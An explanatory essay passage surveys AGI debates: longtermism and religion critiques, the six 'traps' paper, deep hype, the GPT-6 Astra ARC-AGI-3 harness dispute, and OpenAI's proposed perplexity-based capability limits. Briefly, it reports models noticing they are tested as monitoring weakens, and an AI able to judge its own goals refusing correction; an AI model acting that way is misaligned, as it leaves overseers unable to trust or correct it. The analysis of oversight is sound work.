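Torres's main moral criticism concerns longtermism. Bostrom estimated that the accessible universe could hold 10^58 digital people. If so, reducing the risk of extinction by one part in 10^40 would be worth 10^18 lives on average, more than a hundred million times the number of people alive today. In Truthdig, Torres concludes that people who accept this arithmetic could justify almost anything to protect the future. Gebru adds that longtermism suits billionaires, because by its reasoning they should spend their money on saving humanity instead of giving it to the people they are exploiting.

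Brennan replies that the movements' philosophers usually treat such conclusions as paradoxes to solve, and that funders such as Open Philanthropy support present people as well as future ones. A 10 per cent chance that AI kills everyone within 30 years amounts to about 820 million expected deaths among people now alive, so anyone who believes the risk is that high can justify working on AI safety without counting digital descendants. Brennan therefore thinks the disagreement is mainly about facts, and that whether people worry more about AI or climate change depends on how seriously they take the AI risk.

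This is a good answer to the claim that concern about AI depends on longtermism, but it is less reassuring about how people behave once they believe everything is at stake. Brennan admits that these movements are unusual in acting on the conclusions of moral philosophy, and that the danger comes from this. Musk signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI, and announced his own AI company, xAI, that July. Gebru and Torres see a cycle in which a person warns that AI could cause catastrophe and then offers to build a safe version.

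They also give examples of damage that has already happened:

- Kenyan workers labelled descriptions of sexual abuse and violence for OpenAI's filters for as little as $1.32 an hour.
- In December 2023 the makers of LAION-5B, a collection of about five billion images used to train image generators, withdrew it after a researcher found child sexual abuse material in it.
- Investors turned away from Lesan AI, a start-up that translates Ethiopian languages, because they thought OpenAI and Meta had made it obsolete, although the large models performed poorly in those languages.
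- Meta withdrew Galactica, a model that it said could summarise papers and solve mathematical problems, three days after releasing it, because users had got it to produce authoritative-sounding nonsense.

These harms happened, but the pursuit of AGI did not cause all of them to the same degree. The firm that employed the Kenyan labellers also supplied moderators to police Facebook, and low pay in outsourced work does not depend on hopes for a posthuman future. The Lesan case supports Gebru and Torres better, because a useful specialist lost its funding over the exaggerated claim that a few systems could do everything. Galactica supports the point about testing. Engineers can check a program that translates medical leaflets against a list of errors that would endanger patients, but they cannot draw up such a list for a program meant to answer any question.

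The final recommendation therefore has some support even if the historical argument about eugenics is wrong. But people want general systems, and someone who uses one program to draft letters, explain a contract and correct code may not accept three separate ones. Regulators could instead require a company to test a general system for each risky use, such as medical advice, before offering it for that use. That would address much of the safety concern without ending the pursuit of AGI, but it would do little about the energy the models use or the working conditions of the people who label data.

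Brennan ends by attacking Torres, who once proposed that we "slow down or completely halt further technological innovation". For most of history, Brennan answers, only half of all children lived to 15, while 96 per cent do now. This is a serious objection to a general halt, but not to the paper's recommendation of well-scoped systems, which include incubators for premature babies.

### AGI as a religion

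Torres describes the bundle as a secular religion. In this account, atheists who missed the hope that faith provides invented a heaven that people would build themselves, where uploaded minds would live forever and frozen bodies would be resurrected. AGI would be its god, or its demon if it turned on its makers. Brennan objects that atheists have sought meaning in improving this world since at least the *Humanist Manifesto* of 1933, and that this is hardly sinister.

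Scholars had made similar comparisons long before. The historian David Noble, in *The Religion of Technology* (1997), argued that Western inventors since the Middle Ages had hoped to recover the perfection that Adam lost, and that AI researchers continued this hope by trying to free the mind from the body. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, compared Moravec's and Kurzweil's forecasts with ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. Both kinds of writer are dissatisfied with the present world, expect a better one soon, and think people will enter it in new bodies. An essay from the Social Science Research Council adds that in both stories a period of upheaval has to come before the new Eden.

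Some advocates encourage the comparison. In 2023 Musk said that by the time courts had decided the copyright cases against AI companies, "we'll have digital God". Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who worked on self-driving cars, founded a church, Way of the Future, to worship a godhead based on AI. Others, such as Amodei, avoid this language.

The anthropologist Beth Singler collected social media posts whose writers said they were "blessed by the algorithm", often because a website had recommended something they liked or shown their work to more people. Many of the writers were at least partly joking. Her work suggests that people readily use religious words for powerful systems they do not understand, whether or not they believe in a coming singularity.

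The comparison with religion helps explain why people devoted their careers to AGI despite little sign of progress, why they formed close communities, and why they keep expecting it after a predicted date passes. Yudkowsky once predicted the singularity for 2025 and still expects superintelligence. But the comparison cannot show that the forecasts are false. Astronomers who saw an asteroid heading for the Earth would also tell a story of imminent doom and possible rescue, and the sensible response would be to check their measurements.

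The argument also does a poor job of explaining why particular scientists changed their minds. Gebru told Truthdig that Yoshua Bengio's sudden alarm about extinction makes her think of a secular religion, because he had not belonged to these movements. Bengio says the rapid improvement of language models persuaded him. Critics can dispute that evidence, but calling his change of mind a conversion does not address it.

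### Later versions of the critique

In *More Everything Forever* (2025), the science journalist and astrophysicist Adam Becker asks whether the promised future is possible. He describes an "ideology of technological salvation" that reduces every problem to a technical one, fits the industry's need for growth, and offers an escape from ordinary limits, including death. He argues that Mars would be a worse place to live than Earth was even after the asteroid strike that killed the dinosaurs, and that growth cannot continue forever. If human energy use grew by 3 per cent a year, it would equal the Sun's entire output in about a thousand years.

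Becker's argument does not depend on where the ideas came from, because a plan that breaks the laws of physics will fail whoever thought of it. But it is more effective against space empires and endless growth than against AGI. Physical limits leave room for machines far more capable than people, so Becker has to rely on doubts about the intelligence explosion and present AI methods, and new evidence can weaken or strengthen those doubts.

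*The AI Con* (2025), by the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, who works at Gebru's institute, stays closer to the original argument. Bender and Hanna argue that AI enthusiasts and people who predict catastrophe both exaggerate what AI can do. Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*, from the same year, relies less on intellectual history. Hao, a journalist who has reported on OpenAI for years, compares the AI companies to colonial empires that take other people's data, labour and natural resources while promising progress for everyone. She bases the comparison on what the companies have done, including their treatment of workers in Kenya, so it would hold even if transhumanism had never influenced OpenAI.

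## The argument that AGI is a poor goal for science

Some AI researchers think AGI would be a bad goal for their field regardless of its history. They argue that scientists cannot aim properly at something nobody can define. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) made this case in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main meetings. The sixteen co-authors work at universities, nonprofits and companies that include Google and Hugging Face. They want researchers to stop treating AGI as a "north-star goal", a single distant aim that guides the whole field.

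### Six traps

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe six "traps", or obstacles to choosing good research goals. They accept that the traps would exist in AI research anyway, but say that talk of AGI makes each one worse.

1. The illusion of consensus arises when people use one word for different aims. Many news reports repeat claims about AGI without asking what the speaker means by it. A minister who hears that AGI is two years away may picture a program that does office work, while the speaker means one that surpasses every scientist.
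2. "Supercharging bad science" is their name for what vague goals do to experiments. One group of researchers credited a model with "imagination" because it could link particular objects to a wider visual scene.
3. Presuming value-neutrality means treating a choice about what matters as purely technical. Their example is the attempt to define a "universal intelligence", as Legg and Hutter did with their formula.
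4. In a goal lottery, luck or money picks the goal instead of merit. Researchers win reputation and funding by topping popular benchmarks, although a model can score well on a test because its training data contained the answers.
5. Generality debt builds up when developers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for. The makers of "holistic" tests, for example, often just collect many narrow ones, which may not match anything users need.
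6. Normalised exclusion means leaving people out when choosing goals. Image software that Google, Apple and Meta used has mistaken Black people for gorillas, and the problem persisted more than eight years after people first reported it.

The gorilla case is good evidence that AI research excludes people, but it is weak evidence against AGI, since software that labels photographs is narrow AI. The pursuit of benchmark scores is also weak evidence against AGI, since researchers pursue them with or without larger ambitions.

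Generality debt depends much more on AGI itself. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list eight meanings that researchers give to "generality". A program that translates two hundred languages is general because it handles varied data. A robot that could learn any household job in a week would be general in another sense, even if it started with none of those skills. A team that has promised generality still has to decide which kind to build.

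Bad science is also a more serious trap when the goal is vague. Suppose a team tries 20 changes to a model, and each has a 5 per cent chance of looking like an improvement by luck. The chance that at least one looks good is about 64 per cent (1 − 0.95²⁰). If the team had said beforehand which change should help, and on which test, it could not pass off a lucky result as a prediction. But if the aim is "progress toward AGI", the team can count a gain on almost any test as success.

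Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that researchers set specific goals, pursue many goals by many routes, and let more people help choose them, including users, data labellers and experts from other fields. A specific goal might be for a hospital laboratory to detect blood infections three hours earlier than its nurses do, without more false alarms, and anyone could check whether it had succeeded. The paper also recommends that funders share computing power more evenly instead of concentrating it on AGI.

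They accept that a field sometimes needs a common aim, as the response to climate change may. If AI needs one, they suggest "supporting and benefiting human beings". That is at least as vague as AGI, and OpenAI has promised since 2018 that AGI will benefit all of humanity. They reply that there are well-established ways to test whether a technology meets people's needs. But those tests apply to a specific product and group of people, so this reply supports the first recommendation better than it supports a new common aim.

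Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also respond to the view that the field should keep AGI as its goal but define it better. Their example is "Levels of AGI", DeepMind's grid of performance and generality, and they admit that such work might avoid the traps. But they object that people usually want AGI as a north star because it would unite the field, which conflicts with pursuing many goals at once. They also think "intelligence" and "generality" sound so valuable that, however carefully researchers define AGI, people will project their hopes and fears onto it, often to support a request for money or power.

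### The values inside a definition

Three of them had already studied definitions of AGI in *Unsocial Intelligence*, where Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that every definition contains a judgement about what is worth building. Intelligence is what philosophers call a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates. "Healthy" is another, since a doctor who calls a patient healthy is both reporting on the body and saying that its condition is good.

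| Question | One answer | A different answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks count? | Economically valuable work (OpenAI's Charter) | Also things that people value for other reasons (Morris and colleagues) |
| Must the system do physical work? | No (Morris and colleagues) | Yes (Wozniak's coffee test) |
| Does it matter how the system works inside? | No, only results count (Morris and colleagues) | Yes, it should be conscious, or learn as children do (some philosophers and psychologists) |
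| Whose ability must it match? | One person's (most benchmarks) | That of all humanity combined (Bostrom, in one of his comparisons) |
| Must it be able to judge its own goals? | No (Legg and Hutter) | Yes (a possibility that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues raise) |

How people define AGI affects what they build. A laboratory whose definition leaves out physical work has less reason to fund robots. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Michael Bhaskar proposed a test in which a machine must turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. A program that made the money by fraud would apparently pass, and one that could teach any child to read might fail.

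By Legg and Hutter's measure, a machine that cared only about making paperclips could be extremely intelligent. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest that intelligence might include working out which goals are worth pursuing. A machine with that ability could refuse a cruel order, but it could also refuse correction, which Yudkowsky wanted his seed AI to accept.

A definition can contain value judgements and still be useful, as "health" is in medicine. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues agree that such judgements are not a flaw, but they object that technical experts make them without acknowledging it, on behalf of people who have no say. Their remedies include citizens' assemblies, in which a selected group of ordinary people debate an issue and advise politicians. In 2024 they left open whether to reshape the idea of AGI or drop it. The argument about values supports opening that choice to more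 people. The case for dropping AGI altogether also depends on the claims about the six traps.

### Hype without a deadline

If AGI is a poor goal for science, its critics need to explain why it has attracted so much money. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) argues that the goal's vagueness helps the people who raise the money. Ordinary hype doesn't last long because it promises a definite product, such as a new kind of insulin, and everyone can see if the product fails. In "deep hype", promoters promise to transform civilisation at some undefined time, so almost nobody can check the promise now.

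Belsunces Gonçalves lists nine kinds of uncertainty that sustain the hype about AGI. Four are about what AGI is, what people would use it for, when it will come and how it would make money. The other five are about its effects on government, the economy, rivalry between states, human survival and ethics. Timing is the clearest example. In September 2024 Altman wrote that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away. The next month Amodei said that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 or much later, and in June 2025 Hassabis named 2030. Near dates give investors a reason to hurry, while later ones mean that nobody can yet be said to have failed.

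Belsunces Gonçalves also quotes the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, which called AGI "purely a marketing term, disconnected from the research sphere". This fairly described how many press releases used the term, but researchers in Goertzel's and Wang's community worked on AGI for years when the name made it harder to get funding.

The theory of deep hype explains a lot about fundraising but is hard to test. Belsunces Gonçalves counts both promises of abundance and warnings of extinction as hype, so it is hard to think of a public statement about AGI that would count against the theory. Belsunces Gonçalves also writes that AGI remains "almost entirely speculative", but by the following year outsiders could measure a model that some people were calling AGI.

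### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released that model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September 2026. Greg Brockman, the company's president, ended a press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He said he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* quotes a report that Brockman also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". Three days later Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia supplies OpenAI's chips, posted "AGI has arrived."

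OpenAI's own announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, was more careful. It described the model as "a new generation of intelligence" and said that it "saturates" the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark with a score of 99.9 per cent. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, designed ARC-AGI-3 to test how efficiently a system learns something new. A player faces a series of small abstract games without instructions, and has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. People can solve all of the games.

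The score depends heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for two harnesses. With the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between steps and compresses long conversations so the model can reuse its earlier work.

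| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better with the Provider Adapter at no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness at maximum effort. In this test, keeping its earlier reasoning helped more than increasing its reasoning effort.

The most widely shared comparison gave Astra 99.9 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous model, 7.8 per cent. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two figures came from different harnesses, and admits that the site's own launch coverage had made the same misleading comparison. With the Standard harness, the comparison is 62.7 to 7.8, which is still an eightfold rise. OpenAI mentioned the different settings in a footnote and said that they better match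 real use, but the misleading comparison still spread. It had already argued in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), that the official harness understated what its models could do. Forlini's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that OpenAI also changed several of Astra's other benchmark figures after publishing them, and raised some.

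The Provider Adapter arguably gives the fairer comparison with people, since people remember what they were thinking a minute ago. The Standard harness gives the fairer comparison between companies. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness, but Astra did not solve them that way.

Even so, the result surprised the benchmark's makers. They had tested about 500 members of the public and recorded how many actions the typical successful player needed on each level. They had expected that a machine might finish a game but need many more attempts than a person. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels.

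ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It called Astra's result a major milestone but wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It had said when it launched the test that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The test's games have fixed rules and definite goals, while much of the real world has neither. A person who learns to run a restaurant, for example, has to deal with customers who change their minds and may have to decide what counts as success.

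Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry, objected to the declaration more than to the result. He replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", and described the post as "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat" (Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*). He was fairly complimentary about Astra itself, writing in a first reaction that several reports suggested "a genuine advance" (quoted by gleem on a physics forum in *On Progress Toward AGI*). He also claimed some credit, because Astra wrote down the rules of each game as symbols, a method he had recommended for nearly a decade. In December 2025 he had said that language models would probably never deliver the revolution their makers promised, though AGI could (Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025)).

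Marcus's critics say that he keeps changing the test for AGI. Forrester, a research and advisory firm, notes that he helped write a definition based on a well-educated adult, then turned to ten requirements from a bet, several of which look more like superintelligence. The complaint is reasonable, but Forrester's own verdict that AGI has arrived and is "just barely competent" depends just as much on the definition it chose.

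Experts who spoke to the Australian magazine Information Age also disputed the claim. Toby Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, was confident that Astra would fail at trivial things an eight-year-old can do, and said there would probably never be a single test for AGI. Rebecca Johnson, of the University of Sydney, thought no definition was stable enough to settle the matter. Altman had recently said AGI was "sort of" here, but also called it an "irrelevant marketing term". Walsh agreed with that description, but added that the term was not so meaningless to a company that needed to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money.

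The episode largely supports the charge of vagueness. Marcus and OpenAI hardly disagreed about what Astra had done, which ARC Prize had measured exactly. They disagreed about whether to call it AGI, and nobody would have learned anything new about the machine by settling that. People also projected their hopes onto AGI, as predicted, within days and despite several published definitions. But ARC-AGI-3 exists because some people wanted to measure the distance to AGI. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues had been sceptical of ARC's earlier tests, which they thought would become one more score to chase. The third version attracted that kind of attention, but it also revealed a real change in what AI can do.

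### The case for a distant goal

Defenders of AGI as a goal argue that a distant aim can unite a field. The neuroscientist Christopher Summerfield accepts that nobody knows exactly what an AGI would look like, but he wants AI researchers to keep learning from human intelligence because he thinks this would produce more useful systems and keep AI, neuroscience and psychology in contact. Morris and colleagues defend the goal because shared levels of AGI would, they say, let researchers compare models, assess risks and measure progress. OpenAI's history gives these defenders some support, since the aim of AGI led the company to concentrate on a few lines of research.

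Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* makes the argument from general methods. It reviews work on chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers in each area tried to build human knowledge into their programs, but methods that made good use of more computing power eventually beat those programs. In computer chess, for example, massive search defeated programs that relied more on a human understanding of the game. Sutton concluded that time spent imitating human thought tends to take time away from improving general methods.

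Sutton's history is mostly about methods rather than goals. A laboratory can use a very general method to solve one problem, as DeepMind did with AlphaFold. His essay therefore does not show that researchers should aim for a single system that does everything. Large language models are better evidence for that aim, because one system can now translate, program and summarise, tasks that used to need separate programs. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues add that Sutton's advice does not specify what the methods should be effective at, or for whom.

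Defenders of AGI can cite the history of neural networks to show what a general method can do with enough computing power. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues use the same history to show the danger of a field favouring one approach, since researchers neglected neural networks for decades while industry funded expert systems, programs built from hand-written rules. Their point matters more now that so many laboratories train the same kind of model. If the next important idea is something else, the people working on it may have only the computing power that AGI companies don't use.

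### What AI researchers say they want

Company leaders have the money to set the field's direction, but many researchers would choose a different one. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a leading learned society, surveyed researchers about AGI for its March 2025 report on the future of the field. Most of the 475 respondents worked in universities.

- 77 per cent gave priority to AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, and 23 per cent to the direct pursuit of AGI.
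- 76 per cent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.
- About 70 per cent opposed halting AGI research until people could fully control such systems.
- 82 per cent thought that AGI should be publicly owned if private organisations developed it.

Altman, who was turning OpenAI toward superintelligence that year, was closer to the 23 per cent. The two groups also differ on public ownership, since OpenAI offers the public access to its AI but not ownership. Most respondents agreed with the companies at the time about whether to halt research. Since then Amodei has called for the industry to slow down and OpenAI has paused some of its training, so in September 2026 some company leaders sounded more cautious than the researchers had a year and a half earlier.

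The answers about scaling are also out of date because they came before GPT-5 and every later model. Astra was OpenAI's largest training run so far, using more than 100,000 specialised chips, according to Axios, which might suggest that the 76 per cent were too pessimistic. But OpenAI also credits advances in reinforcement learning and alignment, and other AI models helped supervise the training, so someone who expected scale alone to fail could still claim to have been right. People also cannot agree whether Astra is AGI, so they cannot say whether the forecast has failed.

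The question about priorities asked respondents to choose between pursuing AGI and seeking an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, which many of them probably don't see as alternatives. Hardly anyone opposes such a balance, and Hassabis or Amodei would say that they are pursuing AGI to achieve it. Respondents may also have had different machines in mind when they answered about "AGI", so the percentages could reflect an illusion of consensus. The 475 respondents chose to take part and are a small fraction of a field with many thousands of members.

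Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, which had nearly six times as many respondents, found broad agreement that research on reducing AI's risks deserved higher priority, but respondents disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity. Neither survey measures how much influence these researchers have on the work. A few thousand people in a handful of companies train the most powerful models, and they could keep building the same things even if most academics rejected their goal.

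## Superintelligence with limits

Some developers of the most powerful models have begun to qualify their goal. In 2024 and 2025, three company leaders promised safe, personal or humanist superintelligence. In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders went further and proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people. Dario Amodei wants the industry to move more slowly, and campaigners want governments to ban superintelligence until scientists know how to control it.

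### Safe, personal and humanist superintelligence

Ilya Sutskever, who co-led OpenAI's superalignment team, left the company in May 2024. A month later he founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with the investor Daniel Gross and the researcher Daniel Levy. They announced "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". They planned to improve capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead, and to release nothing else first, so that product deadlines would not rush them. They did not say how intelligent the product would be, or how anyone could tell that safety was ahead.

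SSI has published little about its methods, but in November 2025 Sutskever told Patel's podcast that he thought the most important problem was that models generalise much worse than people do. He said this was why they do very well on tests and then make baffling mistakes in ordinary use. He compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best in the world, while the other practises for 100 hours and does nearly as well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and Sutskever thought today's models resembled the first. He wanted a machine that could learn any job as readily as a very bright teenager, rather than one that already knew every job when it was released. SSI had raised about $3 billion by then, far less than its largest rivals spend, so it had a practical reason to look for better ideas instead of more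 computers.

Sutskever had also become less sure about going straight to superintelligence without releasing anything first, since people would prepare better if they could see powerful AI at work. He thought capping the power of the strongest systems would help, but he did not know how to do it.

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, published a short letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, in July 2025. He wanted everyone to have a superintelligence that knows them well and helps them pursue their own aims, and expected people to use it mainly through glasses that see and hear what the wearer sees and hears. He wrote that rivals instead wanted to automate all valuable work and leave humanity to live on a share of the output. Meta had just put its AI research into a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and planned to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres.

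"Personal" describes who directs the machine and doesn't limit its ability. If the machine were as capable as Zuckerberg hoped, some owners would use it against other people, for example to break into their bank accounts. He acknowledged new safety concerns and wrote that Meta would have to be careful about which models it released for anyone to download and run. Meta earns nearly all its revenue from advertising, so it would profit from a device that watches its owner all day even if its assistant were ordinary.

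Mustafa Suleyman, who now runs Microsoft's AI division, is the only one of the three to have proposed limits on the AI itself. In his November 2025 essay *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, he rejected "an unbounded and unlimited entity with high degrees of autonomy". He called for advanced systems that work on particular problems, mostly within one field, and stay under human control. The essay came out days after a new agreement with OpenAI left Microsoft free to pursue AGI on its own.

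Suleyman's examples were an AI companion, clean energy and medicine. In a Microsoft study earlier that year, an AI system correctly diagnosed about 85 per cent of a set of very hard published cases, while practising doctors correctly diagnosed about 20 per cent. The doctors could not look anything up or consult colleagues, so the study overstates the system's advantage over a real hospital. Suleyman's plan implies research like DeepMind's work on AlphaFold, and work on containing systems that act for themselves.

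Suleyman limits breadth and autonomy but not performance within each field. The term "superintelligence" may therefore not fit, since a program that outdoes every doctor but can do nothing else is superhuman narrow AI. By November 2026 Microsoft had trained MAI-2, and Suleyman put its base model in the same range as the one behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A base model is a broad predictor of text and code that a company then builds its products from. If Microsoft makes its specialised systems from such models, the limits depend on how it uses them, not on what they could do.

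### The ceiling OpenAI proposed

On 30 November 2026, in a post for OpenAI called *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed two principles as a basis for common standards among AI developers:

1. There should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". Even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. The limits could rise as safety techniques improve and as people become more capable.
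2. Before going past each of a series of capability thresholds, a developer should have to show that it has sufficient safeguards. At the first threshold, the test should be monitorability, meaning whether people can still follow what a model is doing.

They added that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up humanity's control over its future.

In 2023 OpenAI's founders suggested limiting only how much AI improves each year. The new proposal would cap its intelligence until someone agreed to raise the cap, so OpenAI would no longer be pursuing intelligence without a set limit. But neither principle sets a final maximum. Because the limits are relative to people, they would also rise if people made themselves more intelligent, as transhumanists have long wanted to do.

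Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to a company that did not. They also gave no date. They wrote that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but proposed no way to decide. In a message reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called the proposal a high-level idea whose details would matter a lot. He admitted that it was not a natural position for him, since he loved technological acceleration, "but I love people more".

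The Canadian education researcher Stephen Downes was harsher. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a commentary with the same title as the post, calls the post "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That is fair to the first principle as written, because a limit that companies may raise whenever they feel confident would not hold them back for long. The second principle could hold them back if somebody other than the company judged the safeguards.

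### Perplexity

In particular, the post recommends measuring perplexity, which it calls OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ". Jakub Pachocki had argued for this measure eight days earlier in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each token it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To score the model, engineers look up the probability it gave to the token that actually came, take the logarithm, drop the minus sign, and average the results over a long text. That average is the cross-entropy loss, or log-perplexity:

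L = −(1/N) × Σ ln(pᵢ), and perplexity = e^L

Here N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th correct token. A lower score means better predictions. A model with a perplexity of 4 is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among four equally likely tokens.

Suppose a text has two tokens, and a model gave the first a probability of 0.9 and the second 0.1. The losses are 0.105 and 2.303, which average 1.204. Converted back to a probability, that is e^(−1.204), or 0.3, so the model did as well as one that gave 0.3 to both tokens. This average, the geometric mean, is lower than the ordinary average of 0.5 because a very low probability for a token that actually appears pulls it down sharply.

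OpenAI measures log-perplexity on a sample of its internal code that it keeps out of training. The table converts Pachocki's figures into average probabilities, on the assumption that he uses the natural logarithm (base e), as AI researchers normally do.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Average probability given to the correct token | What came with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
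| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later internal model | about 0.76 | 47% | Solutions to open mathematical problems |
| The range Pachocki discusses next | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% | Unknown |

With base 2 instead, GPT-3.5's figure would be 50 per cent and the later model's 59 per cent.

The rise from 37 to 47 per cent compounds with each token, so the later model would give a typical passage of ten tokens about ten times the probability that GPT-3.5 gives it, and a passage of a hundred tokens about ten billion times. The same scores measure compression, which Hutter's prize rewards. GPT-3.5 could in principle store a million tokens of this code in about 179 kilobytes, and the later model in about 137.

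Pachocki prefers this measure to ordinary benchmarks because each generation of models soon outgrows the tests made for the previous one. He also argues that surprising abilities come from training on prediction, and that later training mostly brings them out. His main example is mathematics. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year, and when it switched to a model at about 0.76, answers to long-standing questions began to arrive one after another in a single Slack thread.

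He thinks something similar could happen in AI research. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, he wrote that an avalanche of basic advances in training could come "as soon as 2027", partly because researchers have often overlooked simple ideas for years. He expects new transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but OpenAI does not know what they will be and may not be testing for them. He also expects methods for checking a model's behaviour to get worse, and models to notice more often that they are being tested. Pachocki had already described the weakening of monitoring in September. He therefore wants developers to agree on a score that none of them will go below until they reach a concrete milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes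 that he did not name the score or a starting date.

### Weaknesses of the measure

Pachocki himself listed four problems with perplexity, which Mint's *Explained* quotes. Companies test on different data, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity does not correspond to any task people care about, and it misses progress made after a model's first stage of training. Nobody knows the lowest possible score, because some of what people write is unpredictable.

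The comparison problem is partly technical, because companies divide text into tokens differently. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*, by Taylor and McCoy, describes how this distorts scores. If one model splits a passage into 250 tokens with an average loss of 1.0, and another splits it into 200 tokens with an average loss of 1.2, the first has the lower average loss. But its total loss is 250, compared with 240 for the second, so the second model predicted the passage better.

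Suleyman, who publicly supported OpenAI's proposal, suggested measuring loss per byte of text instead, which would remove this effect. He also reported that MAI-2's base model scores 0.819 on OpenAI's test. That score is directly comparable with OpenAI's because Microsoft, unlike other companies, uses the same tokens and has permission to use the test. A common limit would therefore need a common test, and someone would have to keep it secret, because a company that trained on the answers would get a misleadingly good score.

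A bigger problem is that models also improve after the first stage of training. On his blog thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's graph shows little change between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. GPT-5.2 was far more capable because OpenAI had trained it to reason at length before answering. A limit based only on perplexity would have captured almost none of that progress, and a company that reached the limit could keep improving its products the same way. Altman and Brockman want to use perplexity alongside other evaluations, which answers the objection in principle, but they did not specify those evaluations.

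A low score does not guarantee correct answers either, according to Google DeepMind researchers cited in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. A model that always ranks the right token first but gives it a probability of only 0.6 has a loss of 0.51. Another model gives the right token a probability of 0.99 nine times out of ten, and 0.05 on the tenth, when it confidently picks a different token. Its loss is 0.31, so it scores better despite making more mistakes.

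The unknown floor matters when choosing a limit. If the best possible score on OpenAI's code were 0.5, a move from 0.76 to 0.68 would cover about 31 per cent of the remaining distance. If it were 0.65, the same move would cover about 73 per cent. Pachocki accepts that small gains near the floor could bring large leaps in intelligence, so a drop of a given size could add more danger there than at higher scores.

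Yudkowsky commented that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. This weakens the proposal, because anyone setting a limit of, say, 0.70 would be guessing which abilities models below it would have. Pachocki also admits this, but he argues that people who cannot foresee what the next model will do have a reason to stop at a known point and prepare. Mowshowitz adds that scores and mathematics may have improved together only because everything was improving at once. He still thinks the measure is useful, at least for following one company's models over time.

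Perplexity also measures how well a model predicts a text, not how the model compares with a person. Altman and Brockman want limits on how smart AI is relative to people, but no perplexity score on OpenAI's code corresponds to "twice as intelligent as a human", and there may be no sensible way to define one. Researchers could compare models with programmers at guessing the next token, but that would only show who predicts code better, which isn't really what the public would be deciding about.

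### Amodei's slower pace

Amodei (2026) made a different proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September. He argued that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, and that companies must slow down so that work on its risks can keep up. He wanted companies to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, democratic governments and industry to control the pace together, and the United States to seek coordination with China while keeping its chip export controls.

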